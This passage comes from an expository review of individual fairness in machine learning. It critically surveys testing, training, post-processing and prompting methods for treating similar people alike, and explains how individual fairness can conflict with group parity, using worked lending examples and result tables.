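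#### Predictions that depend on the sample

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied how much predictions depend on which records happen to be in the training set. They drew 101 random samples from the same training records, trained a model on each and compared the predictions for people whose records they had held back. If *B*₀ models predict one outcome for a person and *B*₁ predict the other, with *B* models in total, that person's self-consistency is

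1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)),

which is the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree about her. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

For random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 forests disagreed with the rest. For nearly a quarter of the people, it was about 0.5, so their prediction was effectively a coin toss. On the Adult data, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

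Cooper and colleagues did not give their models the protected attribute, so every model passes the swap test for everybody. Their results bear instead on the general form of individual fairness. If a person's prediction changes with the training sample, she and the people who resemble her probably lie near the boundary between the two outcomes in many of the models. Any single model is then likely to give some of them a different prediction from hers. This inference is plausible, but the study did not directly compare how the models treated similar people.

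### Looking inside the network

Some tools try to explain a model's failures by describing the inputs where they occur. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) presents one that derives simple rules from discriminatory pairs, and the tool located known faults in over 83% of cases. Tools that examine the model's inner workings are rarer. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 164 publications and found that they hardly used such methods.

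In *NeuronFair*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave a network pairs of inputs that differed only in the sensitive attribute, and measured how much each neuron's output changed on average. They called the neurons that changed most "biased neurons". In a network trained on the census data, gender had its largest effect in the second hidden layer.

Zheng and colleagues write that discrimination fell when they set these neurons to zero, and conclude that the neurons cause it, but they give no figure for this test. The improvements they measured came from retraining the networks on discriminatory pairs, which cut the swap rate for gender in the census network from 2.88% to 0.19%. Since retraining can change every weight in a network, this result provides little evidence about whether the biased neurons were responsible.

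Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, ran the missing experiment on ten networks with a tool called DICE. Like HyFair, DICE counts how many clearly different scores an applicant can get when only their protected values change. It then finds the layer where sensitivity to these values increases most, forces one neuron at a time in that layer to stay on or off, and counts the scores again. The table shows the more effective of the two interventions for six of the networks.

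| Network | Different scores before | Different scores after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student performance | 6.4 | 2.3 | 100% | 98.0% |
| COMPAS | 5.2 | 2.7 | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Bank marketing | 6.0 | 3.2 | 92.3% | 89.3% |
| Census income | 22.7 | 18.2 | 88.2% | 85.0% |
| Credit default | 8.1 | 6.7 | 82.7% | 82.2% |
| Heart disease | 6.9 | 6.6 | 96.0% | 91.6% |

Because the researchers changed only one neuron, the results show that these neurons carry part of the effect. But in seven of the ten networks, the best intervention removed less than a third of the different scores, and it never removed all the variation. Most of the dependence on protected attributes must therefore also involve other neurons. Accuracy fell every time, so the neurons also contributed to correct predictions.

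The student performance network and one German Credit network were 100% accurate before the intervention. Nobody can predict grades or loan repayment perfectly from such data, so the networks had probably memorised the records on which their accuracy was measured. Networks trained with more protection against memorising might spread the effect differently.

Monjezi and colleagues also suggest that a fault's location can reveal its origin. They blame the training data if the sensitivity arises at the input layer, and suspect the training process if it arises deeper in the network. Their experiments don't support this distinction. A network trained on biased loan officers' decisions could easily combine gender with income in its second layer, so the fault would appear deep in the network even though it came from the labels. A better test would train the same network twice, once on labels with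 a known bias and once with that bias removed, and compare where the sensitivity arises.

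## Can a model be trained or corrected to treat similar people alike?

Ordinary training doesn't compare people with each other, so most remedies add a comparison. Benítez-Peña and colleagues sort the methods by whether they change the data before training, the objective during training or the predictions afterwards. They cite a review of methods for reducing bias that counted 123 publications on data, 212 on training and 56 on predictions.

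Deleting the sensitive attribute is enough to pass the swap test. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it does something deletion can't, such as protecting people who differ in a proxy for that attribute or slightly in income. Retraining on discriminatory pairs, the fix that most testing tools offer, reduced swap rates but rarely eliminated them.

### Before training: placing similar people close together

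Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues divide the work among three parties in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020). A regulator writes a rule for who counts as similar. For example, two applicants might count as similar if they match in every category except race and differ by at most a small amount in each numerical feature. A data producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each applicant into a short list of numbers called a representation. A lender then trains its classifier on the representations.

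The producer trains the encoder to minimise

prediction loss + γ × max(distance between the representations of *x* and *x*\* − δ, 0),

averaged over the training records. Here *x*\* is a similar applicant whom a search program has picked because their representation lies far from that of *x*. The distance is the largest difference in any one number, and δ is the distance that the producer tolerates. The weight γ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy.

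The resulting tool, LCIFR, can then prove that the system treats a particular applicant fairly:

1. The producer uses a solver to compute ε, the greatest distance between her representation and that of any similar applicant, real or hypothetical.
2. The lender uses a solver to prove that its classifier gives the same decision for every representation within ε of hers.

If both steps succeed, every applicant who counts as similar to her gets the same decision. The lender needs only her representation and ε, so it doesn't have to see her original data or the regulator's rule. The proof took an average of 0.02 to 1.23 seconds per person, depending on the dataset.

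For the results in the table, two people counted as similar if they differed only in chosen categories, such as race, and slightly in their numerical features. Ruoss and colleagues measured accuracy and fairness on people who were not in the training data.

| Data | Proved fair, ordinary encoder | Proved fair, LCIFR | Accuracy, ordinary encoder | Accuracy, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
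| COMPAS | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
| Communities and Crime | 6.2% | 63.3% | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| German Credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

The shares of people proved to be treated fairly are lower bounds, because the proof can fail for someone who is treated fairly. Some representations within ε of a person's own don't correspond to anyone similar to her, and the proof fails if the classifier treats any of them differently from hers.

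The Health result is the most impressive, because the share rose from a quarter to nearly everyone without reducing accuracy. The German Credit result is much less useful, because approving everybody in that dataset would be about as accurate as LCIFR and perfectly fair. The Law School figure is low partly because the researchers gave fairness little weight there.

When similar people could differ only in the chosen categories, LCIFR proved fairness for everyone on four datasets, for 99.8% of people on Health, and for 51.1% on Law School. Deleting those categories would have guaranteed fairness for everyone on all six datasets. LCIFR is therefore most useful when people with small numerical differences also count as similar.

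A producer can also reuse the representations for tasks it didn't plan for. On the Health data, Ruoss and colleagues trained classifiers to predict five groups of medical conditions that the encoder had not been trained on, and proved fairness for 86% to 98% of people. They acknowledge that a dishonest producer could defeat the scheme, and that a regulator could write a bias into the rule without noticing.

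### During training: searching for the worst version of each person

*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) builds the comparison between similar people into training. Its method, SenSR, uses a similarity metric that doesn't count differences along chosen "sensitive directions". In the paper's experiment on the Adult census data, these were recorded gender, recorded race, and the combination of other features that best predicts gender, so the metric excludes some proxies as well as the attributes themselves.

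SenSR repeats two steps on small batches of training records:

1. **Inner search.** For each person *x* with label *y*, the program looks for an altered person *x*\* that maximises loss(*x*\*, *y*) − λ*d*(*x*, *x*\*)². Moving along a sensitive direction costs nothing, while any other change costs more the further it goes.
2. **Outer update.** The program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered people. It also raises the price λ if they moved further on average than a fixed budget allows, and lowers it if they moved less.

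In the earlier loan model, log-odds = *s* + 0.4*a*, where *a* is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. If the loan officers refused a woman with *s* = −0.1, her log-odds are −0.1 and the loss is 0.64. Recording her as a man raises the log-odds to 0.3 and the loss to 0.85, so the search makes that change. If they approved a man with the same *s*, recording him as a woman raises the loss from 0.55 to 0.74.

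As long as being a man raises an applicant's score, the search changes every refused applicant to a man and every approved applicant to a woman. Being a man is then associated with refusal in the altered records, so the update lowers its weight from 0.4. Once the weight reaches zero, changing gender no longer increases the loss.

#### What SenSR achieved

Yurochkin and colleagues made copies of each held-out census record that differed only in gender and race, and checked whether all four combinations got the same prediction. They also compared each person recorded as a husband with the same person recorded as a wife. The rates are for real people's records, unlike most swap rates in the testing literature. The middle column shows a simpler remedy, removing the sensitive directions from the data and then training as usual.

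| Measure | Ordinary training | Directions removed | SenSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every gender and race | 86.5% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Same prediction as husband and as wife | 84.8% | 86.8% | 93.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.9% | 82.7% | 78.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people above and below the $50,000 income line.

Removing the sensitive directions meant that changing gender or race no longer changed any predictions, and accuracy barely fell. SenSR did better only on the spouse test, where it cut the share of changed predictions from 15.2% to 6.6% but lowered accuracy by four percentage points. Yurochkin and colleagues see this as evidence that the fairness generalises, since "husband" and "wife" were not themselves sensitive directions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the combination of features that best predicts gender probably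 relies heavily on those two words.

SenSR was also tested on a network that was trained to classify words as positive or negative and then given people's names. With ordinary training, white-sounding names scored 7.01 points higher on average than Black-sounding ones. SenSR learned its sensitive directions from a list of New York baby names and reduced the gap to 0.30, while accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%.

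Using the test names as the sensitive directions reduced the gap further, to 0.11, but it worked less well on a comparison that involved no names. The scores for "Let's go get Italian food" and the same sentence about Mexican food differed by 1.11 points, compared with 0.23 with the baby-name version and 4.10 with ordinary training. A model can therefore overfit to a list of examples that should be treated alike, just as it can overfit to labels.

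#### Comparing predictions with each other

SenSR compares each altered person's prediction with the original person's label, so it mixes fairness with accuracy. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, compare the two predictions instead. Their training minimises

average loss + ρ*R*.

To calculate *R*, the program gives each person an altered counterpart and averages the differences between the model's predictions for the two. It picks the counterparts that make this average as large as possible, while keeping their average distance from the originals at or below ε. A larger ρ gives fairness more weight. *R* doesn't depend on the labels, so a model that gives everybody the same prediction has a perfect *R* of zero.

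A small *R* limits how many people the model can treat very differently from a close counterpart. If *R* is at most δ, then at most a fraction δ/τ of people have a counterpart within ε whose prediction differs from theirs by τ or more. For example, if *R* = 0.01, at most 10% of people have a counterpart within ε whose approval chance differs from theirs by ten percentage points or more.

### Why fairness can carry over to new people

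A lender can measure fairness only on the people in its records, but it wants to treat future applicants fairly too. The original Lipschitz condition covers every possible pair of people, so checking a sample can't establish that it holds. If one pair in a billion breaks the condition, a sample of a million pairs will almost certainly contain no violation.

A sample can support the weaker condition of Rothblum and Yona, which allows some slack τ and a small share α of violating pairs. With τ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the approval chances of two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by up to 15 percentage points, and 1% of pairs may differ by any amount.

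That 1% of pairs can all involve the same few people. A pool of 10,000 applicants contains about 50 million pairs, so roughly 500,000 may break the limit. This is enough for 50 applicants to be treated unfairly compared with everyone else in the pool.

The share of violating pairs is an average, so a large sample estimates it well. Suppose a lender accepts a model only if at most 1% of the sampled pairs are violations, and wants a 99% chance of rejecting a model whose true share is 3% or more. For one model chosen in advance, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires about 5,800 independent pairs. Training, however, picks a model because it did well on the sample, so its good result may be luck. If training chooses among a million models, the same assurance for all of them at once requires about 23,000 pairs, because the number of pairs grows only with the logarithm of the number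 of models.

In practice, training chooses among infinitely many models, so the proofs use a measure of how varied the models are instead of their number. Using this approach, Yurochkin and Sun prove that, with high probability, the value of *R* on the training sample is close to its value in the whole population for every model under consideration. The possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a sample four times as large halves it. A developer can therefore measure *R* after training and use it as approximate evidence of its value for new applicants from the same population.

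Rothblum and Yona give efficient algorithms for training linear and logistic models. With high probability, the resulting model is approximately fair in the population and nearly as accurate as the best model of the same type that meets somewhat stricter fairness limits.

Yurochkin and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for SenSR that holds if some model of the chosen type is both accurate and fair. Part of the possible error comes from mistakes in the similarity metric, and more training records do not reduce that part. All these guarantees also assume that future applicants resemble past ones, so they could fail if the lender started advertising to a new group.

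### Keeping a network fair throughout training

Zhang and Sun aim for strict fairness for every possible input, a stronger result than any of these averages. They start with a network of tiny random weights that the verification program Fairify has proved fair, then try to train it without introducing any dependence on the sensitive attribute.

To do this, they scramble the attribute during training with randomised response, a technique from surveys on embarrassing topics. If the attribute has *k* possible values, the program keeps the true one with probability *e*^γ/(*e*^γ + *k* − 1) and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. (This γ is unrelated to the weight in LCIFR.) With two values, γ = 1.1 keeps the true value about three times in four, while γ = 0 keeps it half the time. They look for a γ at which the updates that would make the network depend on the attribute cancel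 out on average.

Fairify checks a network after training. It can prove that the finished network is fair, however the developer trained it, but it may not produce a proof and doesn't improve the network. Among 25 networks from earlier research, Fairify found violations in 19, reached no verdict on six and proved none fair.

Untrained networks are much easier to verify. Fairify took 2 to 38 minutes on each of the six untrained networks. On a trained census network, it took 178 minutes to check 21 of 16,000 regions of possible inputs, and found violations in 15 of those 21.

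Zhang and Sun describe their trained network as guaranteed to be fair, but their theorem shows only that a training update preserves fairness on average, using an approximation that holds for small steps. Actual updates depend on random draws, and small deviations could build up over thousands of steps. They tested the trained networks on held-out records but did not run Fairify on them, so their claim about every possible input rests on the proof alone.

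For nine combinations of dataset and attribute, changing the attribute never changed the networks' prediction for a held-out person. With ordinary training, the prediction stayed the same for 84% to 97% of people on the census, bank, credit and COMPAS data. Accuracy hardly changed on most datasets (for gender in the census data, it went from 83.30% to 83.23%), but for race in COMPAS it dropped from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training on the census data took 2% longer than usual, while LCIFR took about four times as long.

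Zhang and Sun also report that models trained in the ordinary way passed the swap test for only 64.1% of people on Health and 25.6% on Law School. These figures exactly match the shares that Ruoss and colleagues could prove fair on the same datasets, so they are probably lower bounds. The other three quarters of the law students would not necessarily have received a different prediction.

The study doesn't include a model trained without the sensitive attribute. Such a model would also pass every swap test, so it isn't clear what the more complicated training adds.

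### After training: smoothing the predictions

A lender that has bought a model, or can't afford to retrain one, can still adjust its predictions. Petersen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, treat this as smoothing over a graph, a network in which links connect similar people. Let *ŷ*ᵢ be the model's original prediction for person *i*, *f*ᵢ the adjusted one and *W*ᵢⱼ the strength of the link between *i* and *j*. The adjusted predictions minimise

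the sum over all people of (*f*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² + λ × the sum over all linked pairs of *W*ᵢⱼ(*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ)².

The first sum keeps the predictions close to the originals, and the second penalises differences between similar people. The solution has an exact formula,

*f* = (*I* + λ*L*)⁻¹*ŷ*,

where *I* is the identity matrix and *L* is the graph Laplacian, a table built from the links. Each diagonal entry of *L* is the total strength of one person's links, and the other entries are −*W*ᵢⱼ.

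Suppose applicant B is similar to both A and C, with links of strength 1, but A and C are not linked to each other. The model gives A an 80% chance of repaying, and B and C a 40% chance each.

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

With λ = 1, smoothing reduces the difference between A and B from 0.40 to 0.15. However, B and C used to have the same prediction and are now 0.05 apart, because only B is linked to A. A hard threshold can still separate similar people after smoothing. If the lender approves everyone at 0.50 or above, it now approves B and refuses C, although they are similar and used to get the same decision.

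With λ = 10, the lender approves all three. As λ grows further, everyone in a connected group gets the group's average, so the predictions no longer distinguish between its members. The adjusted predictions also depend on who else applied. If B and C had not applied, A would have kept her 0.80.

### Penalising distance from the neighbours' average

The same graph penalty can be part of the training objective. Zhao and Ng, whose fairness score compares each person with the average of her neighbours, turn that score into a penalty of their own. Their training minimises

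prediction loss + λ × the average of (*f*ᵢ − the weighted average prediction of *i*'s neighbours)².

The method was compared with the graph penalty, SenSR and SenSeI on the Adult data. The table shows the number of held-out people whose prediction differed from their neighbours' average by more than half a percentage point.

| Training method | Balanced accuracy | People over the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
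| SenSR | 76.65% | 50.0% |
| SenSeI | 71.00% | 19.4% |
| Graph penalty on pairs | 73.45% | 18.0% |
| Neighbourhood-average penalty | 73.67% | 18.1% |

Zhao and Ng's penalty has a clear advantage over SenSeI, with similar fairness and better accuracy. But they tuned λ for both graph-based penalties, ran SenSeI with its default settings, and measured fairness by what their own penalty targets. The older graph penalty did almost exactly as well as theirs, and a difference of 0.2 percentage points in one train-test split is too small to favour either graph penalty.

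With the strongest penalty, the average difference between neighbours' predicted probabilities also fell, from 0.262 to 0.197 on Adult and from 0.280 to 0.089 on COMPAS.

The effect on predictive performance varied a lot. Zhao and Ng trained models on two small datasets with five random seeds each, and measured how often the model correctly predicted which of two people would be rearrested or die first (guessing would score 0.5). A strong penalty raised this score from 0.557 to 0.643 for rearrests of released prisoners, but lowered it from 0.669 to 0.543 for deaths among heart patients. Smoothing probably helped in the prisoner data by reducing overfitting, while in the heart data it may have removed real differences in risk.

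A developer can also focus the penalty on the people whose predictions differ most from their neighbours'. In a test on salary predictions, a penalty on the average difference left 7.6% of people over the tolerance, while one aimed at the largest differences left 1.3%. But the typical error in the predicted salary rose from about 8,200 to 10,900.

### Interventions on language models

These methods need numerical features, a trainable model or at least a table of scores. People who use a large language model through a company's website can often change only the prompt. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) put the Lipschitz condition into the prompt. They tested this on 1,273 multiple-choice questions from American medical exams, most of which describe a patient.

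A program pairs each question with the most similar other question and gives the model both at once. It prompts the model to identify the decisive clinical facts, score each possible answer, give similar scores to similar cases, and ignore age, gender and race unless they matter clinically. If a question appears in several pairs and gets conflicting answers, the program prompts the model again to reconsider.

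The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, an open model, rose from 68% with ordinary prompts to 84%. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether changing a patient's race or gender changed the answer, or whether similar questions got similar scores. Describing a mathematical condition in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

The accuracy gain may also have little to do with fairness. The new procedure gave the model a second question, more detailed instructions and sometimes another attempt, and the study didn't test these changes separately. Many of the paired questions may not have been very similar. The three most similar pairs that the study shows have similarity scores of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.83, and the questions in the 0.90 pair ask about different things and have different answers.

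Developers who can access a model's internal calculations can also adjust them while the model reads an application. Karvonen and Marks found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and their method sets the activity along those directions to a neutral value. This resembles removing sensitive directions from a table, but it acts on what the model has inferred from a name or a college. Their realistic hiring prompts had produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. With the adjustment, the gaps usually fell below one point and always below 2.5, and the models' general performance changed little.

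This result measures fairness between groups. A gap near zero can hide many discordant pairs, as it did for GPT-5.4-mini in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, so the result doesn't show whether the edit gives individual applicants the same decision under different names.

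## Does individual fairness conflict with fairness between groups?

A lender that treats similar people alike will approve two groups of applicants at nearly the same rate, without trying to, if the groups are similar enough. If the groups differ a lot, the lender may have to choose between individual fairness and fairness between groups, or give up most of the information in its scores. Dwork and colleagues proved exactly how large a gap in approval rates the Lipschitz condition allows.

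### The largest gap a fair rule can produce

The limit is the Earthmover distance between the groups. Picture each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible kinds of applicant, with more earth where the group has more members. The Earthmover distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. If *h*(*x*, *y*) is the amount moved from *x* to *y*, the distance is the smallest possible value of

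the sum over all *x* and *y* of *h*(*x*, *y*) × *d*(*x*, *y*),

where the movements must use up the whole of the first pile and produce exactly the second.

The theorem applies when differences in outcomes are measured by total variation, *d* never exceeds 1, and the distance between two people is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The largest gap in approval rates that any Lipschitz classifier can produce between two groups then equals their Earthmover distance.

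Half of the proof works by matching people. Any way of moving the earth pairs members of group S with members of group T. Within each pair, the chances of approval differ by at most the distance between the two people, *d*(*x*, *y*). The gap between the groups' approval rates is the average difference within pairs, so it can't exceed the average distance within pairs. This holds for every pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance.

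The other half shows that some classifier reaches the limit. Finding the Lipschitz classifier with the largest gap is a linear program. Its dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value, is to find the way of moving the earth that takes the least work. The cap of 1 on distances ensures that the solution fits between 0 and 1, so its values can serve as probabilities.

Suppose that 30% of group S and 60% of group T have high credit scores. The distance between a high scorer and a low scorer is 0.5, and the distance between two people with the same kind of score is zero. The matching with the smallest average distance pairs as many people as possible with someone who has the same kind of score. That leaves 30% of S, all low scorers, to pair with high scorers from T. The Earthmover distance is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the groups' approval rates can differ by at most 15 percentage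 points.

A lender reaches this limit if it approves high scorers with probability 0.9 and low scorers with probability 0.4. It then approves 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55% of S and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of T, a gap of 15 points. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the gap would be 3 points. The gap is always 0.3 times the difference between the two probabilities, so a lender that treats equal scorers alike can reach exact parity only by ignoring credit scores and giving everyone the same chance.

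Under the relative distance, the Earthmover distance is still an upper limit on the gap between groups, but a classifier may not be able to reach it. In this example, the largest possible gap is about 7 points. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether an equally exact formula exists for the relative distance.

### Equal rates that wrong individuals

Dwork and colleagues give three cases in which a decision-maker achieves statistical parity but treats individuals badly. One is the firm mentioned earlier, which fills its quota with unqualified members of a minority.

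In another example, nobody has bad intentions. Suppose the most talented students in group S go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An employer that looks for talent among finance graduates can hire the same proportion of each group and still choose the less talented members of S. As with the car insurer that deleted race, the mistake comes from ignoring group membership. A similarity metric could prevent it by treating an engineering graduate from S as similar to a finance graduate from outside S.

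In the third case, an advertiser shows an advert to the same share of S as of everyone else, but chooses members of S who are likely to want the product and outsiders who almost certainly don't. The people who click will mostly be members of S, so the advertiser learns who belongs to the group. Parity for a group also doesn't protect smaller groups within it. An advertiser could satisfy parity for people with HIV and still single out those who have AIDS. Parity for one attribute doesn't protect another either. The decision tree in the Themis study nearly equalised outcomes for men and women but was highly sensitive to race.

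### Different cut-offs for different groups

A common way to equalise approval rates is to give each group its own threshold. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) calls threshold optimisation a popular class of methods for adjusting a finished model. Suppose a lender approves members of group S who score at least 48 and members of group T who score at least 52. If one applicant from each group scores 50, only the one from S is approved, which breaks the strict form of individual fairness.

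Suppose the groups are the same size and their scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 and means of 48 for S and 52 for T. A single threshold of 50 approves 42% of S and 58% of T, a gap of 16 points. Every applicant passes the swap test, provided the score itself doesn't depend on group. The separate thresholds close the gap by approving exactly half of each group, but the 15.5% of applicants who score between 48 and 52 now fail the swap test.

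Some methods in effect set a separate threshold for each group. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) describes reject-option classification, which treats scores close to 0.5 as uncertain. It gives everyone in that band the good outcome if they belong to the disadvantaged group and the bad outcome if they don't. With a band from 0.48 to 0.52, this is the same as using a cut-off of 0.48 for the disadvantaged group and 0.52 for everyone else. Another method in the paper equalises error rates by reversing some decisions at random, with a different probability for each group.

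Separate thresholds can also reduce accuracy. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) discuss an analysis of the COMPAS tool in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*. If a given score is equally informative about defendants in every group, setting different thresholds for different groups makes the predictions less accurate for at least one group.

#### Why a cleverer adjustment does not help

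Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove that the problem extends beyond thresholds. They consider adjustments that make the distribution of a model's predictions the same in every group while changing the predictions as little as possible, measured by squared error. If the distributions differed before, the adjustment has to depend on group. Where the groups' predictions overlap, two people in different groups with the same original prediction then get different new ones. The distance between their original predictions was zero, so no Lipschitz constant is large enough to allow the difference. The same is true if the lender moves only partway to parity, or adds the same random noise to everyone's prediction.

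In the example, the smallest adjustment adds 2 points to every score in S and subtracts 2 from every score in T. A threshold of 50 on the adjusted scores gives the same decisions as thresholds of 48 for S and 52 for T on the original scores.

A looser rule leaves some room. Suppose that people whose original scores are within ε of each other must have adjusted scores within δ, and that full parity moves no score by more than *K*. Xu and Strohmer prove that the lender can safely make at least a fraction

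(δ − ε) / 2*K*

of the full adjustment, up to all of it. Here *K* is 2. If scores within 1 point of each other may end up 3 points apart, the lender can go halfway, moving each group by 1 point. This tolerance applies to scores, not to decisions.

Xu and Strohmer applied the formula to predictions of law students' grades and of crime rates in American communities. They calculated how much adjustment the rule was guaranteed to allow but did not measure how differently similar people were treated, so their results provide little evidence of how large the conflict is in practice.

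### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues accept that the Lipschitz condition alone can fail to protect a minority. In their example, 10% of people belong to a minority group, S. A metric based on credit splits the population into two distant clusters, and the poorer cluster contains 90% of S but only 10% of everyone else. A lender could replace its offer to that cluster with an openly hostile advert. The lender would then drive away nearly all of S and keep most of its other customers, without treating similar people differently.

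For such cases they propose "fair affirmative action", which guarantees near-parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes it between groups. The procedure has three steps:

1. Assign each member of S a set of counterparts in T, with a probability for each. The counterparts should be as close to her as possible on average, similar members of S must have similar counterparts, and together the assignments must cover T almost evenly.
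2. Find the lender's best Lipschitz rule for T alone. The loss for each member of T also includes the lender's losses on the members of S assigned to that person.
3. Treat each member of S as the rule would treat a counterpart drawn at random with her probabilities.

In the example with high and low scorers, 60% of the counterparts must be high scorers, since 60% of T are. The assignment that keeps people closest to their counterparts would give a high-scoring counterpart to every high scorer in S, and to each low scorer in S with probability 3/7. But these probabilities differ by 0.57, and the condition within S allows a difference of only 0.5. The best permitted probabilities are 0.95 for high scorers and 0.45 for low scorers. If the rule for T still approves high scorers 90% of the time and low scorers 40%, the chances of approval are as follows.

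| Applicants | Group T | Group S, same rule as T | Group S, after the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 90% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Low scorers | 40% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Whole group | 70% | 55% | 70% |

The approval rates are now equal, and high scorers still do better than low scorers within each group. Low scorers in T lose the most, with chances 22.5 points below those of low scorers in S. High scorers in S also lose slightly. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on the unfairness between groups. Each member of S has a largest amount by which her treatment breaks the Lipschitz condition with anyone in T, and the average of these amounts can't exceed the average distance between members of S and their counterparts. Both averages are 0.165 here, so this example reaches the limit.

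Requiring parity and dropping the Lipschitz condition between groups would be simpler, but it would let a lender favour the low scorers in S over the high scorers and still meet its parity target. Matching members of S with close counterparts in T discourages this, because a high scorer in S is then treated mostly like a high scorer in T. Dwork and colleagues leave open how to handle overlapping protected groups, such as women and members of a racial minority.

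They also mention changing the metric until the groups are close together. Their reasoning is that the original metric may miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. One of the strongest members of S would then count as similar to one of the strongest members of T, even if her score is lower.

### Beliefs about why groups differ

Binns argues that the conflict is about this choice of metric. People who disagree about whether to use group or individual measures usually disagree about why the groups differ. Once they settle that question, he thinks, they can express the answer with either kind of measure.

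| Belief about the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from people's own choices | Distance between unadjusted scores | Equal calibration |
| It comes from unjust social structures | Distance between scores adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Equal calibration means a given score corresponds to the same real chance of success in every group. It allows approval rates to differ between groups if their outcomes differ.

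Binns describes a college that concludes that hardship lowers one group's scores on an admissions test by an average of 100 points. The college can treat an applicant from that group who scores 1500 as similar to one from another group who scores 1600, or it can aim for parity between the groups. In a lending example, a bank finds that clerks used to be more lenient with men who repaid late. A woman's late payments are then weaker evidence against her than a man's are against him, and a good metric would account for this.

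The argument works well for the cut-offs of 48 and 52. If disadvantage has lowered every score in S by 4 points, an applicant from S who scores 50 is like one from T who scores 54. The two applicants who both scored 50 are therefore not similar, and the two cut-offs amount to one threshold for everybody. If the difference instead comes from free choices, the lender has no reason to want parity, and a single cut-off of 50 is fair despite the 16-point gap. The conflict arises only when someone measures similarity by unadjusted scores and also demands equal rates.

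But the two measures agree only if people accept one of the two extreme beliefs. Suppose disadvantage accounts for 2 of the 4 points. Adjusting the scores for this gives cut-offs of 49 for S and 51 for T, which approve 46% of S and 54% of T. A metric based on the adjusted scores then conflicts both with parity and with treating equal scores equally. Binns describes his two beliefs as ends of a spectrum, and most real cases probably lie between them.

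Even if everybody agreed about the cause of the difference between the groups, the lender could still be unable to treat each person correctly. In the example with high and low scorers, suppose injustice explains the whole difference, so that 60% of S would have scored high in a fair society. Then three in seven of the low scorers in S deserve to count as high scorers, but the lender can't tell which three from their scores. The lender can produce parity by giving all seven the same chance, 3/7 × 90% + 4/7 × 40% = 61%. But the three still get a lower chance than the 90% they deserve, and the other four get a better chance than equally qualified members of T.

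Binns makes a good case that individual and group fairness don't rest on opposing principles. His solution still requires decision-makers to agree on how much of a difference is unjust, which he accepts is hard empirically and politically.

### Measured trade-offs

Researchers have analysed the conflict in theory more thoroughly than they have measured it in experiments. Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched for work that deals with both kinds of fairness and selected 16 publications, most of which test their methods on the Adult, COMPAS or German Credit data. Only nine of them have public code. The review describes how the methods balance the two aims but doesn't compare their results.

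One experiment indirectly supports the Earthmover theorem. Wu, Blume and Yeung describe a 2022 thesis by Wanying Zhou, who altered the Adult data to bring the groups closer to parity and measured the effect on individual fairness. Individual fairness fell more when the groups started further apart, and it was more likely to fall when their averages differed than when only their spread did.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues measured both kinds of fairness in the same models. They linked people in a network and smoothed their features along the links before running a logistic regression. One version linked each person to their nearest neighbours to promote individual fairness, and another linked people through their group's average to promote parity. The "neighbour gap" in the table is the average difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction for their five nearest neighbours.

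| Data and model | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates | Neighbour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, no smoothing | 79.3% | 26.3 points | 34.9 points |
| German Credit, neighbour links | 77.6% | 13.1 points | 30.4 points |
| German Credit, group links | 76.6% | 15.4 points | 33.2 points |
| Adult, no smoothing | 80.5% | 6.6 points | 7.3 points |
| Adult, neighbour links | 80.9% | 14.1 points | 16.8 points |
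| Adult, group links | 73.4% | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |

On German Credit, where the groups were people above and below 25, neighbour links halved the gap between groups and reduced the neighbour gap, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues think this happened because many people's nearest neighbours belonged to the other age group. Smoothing over neighbours would then also bring the groups closer together, as we would expect from the Earthmover theorem when groups overlap. Combining both sets of links worked less well and left a gap of 27.2 points between groups.

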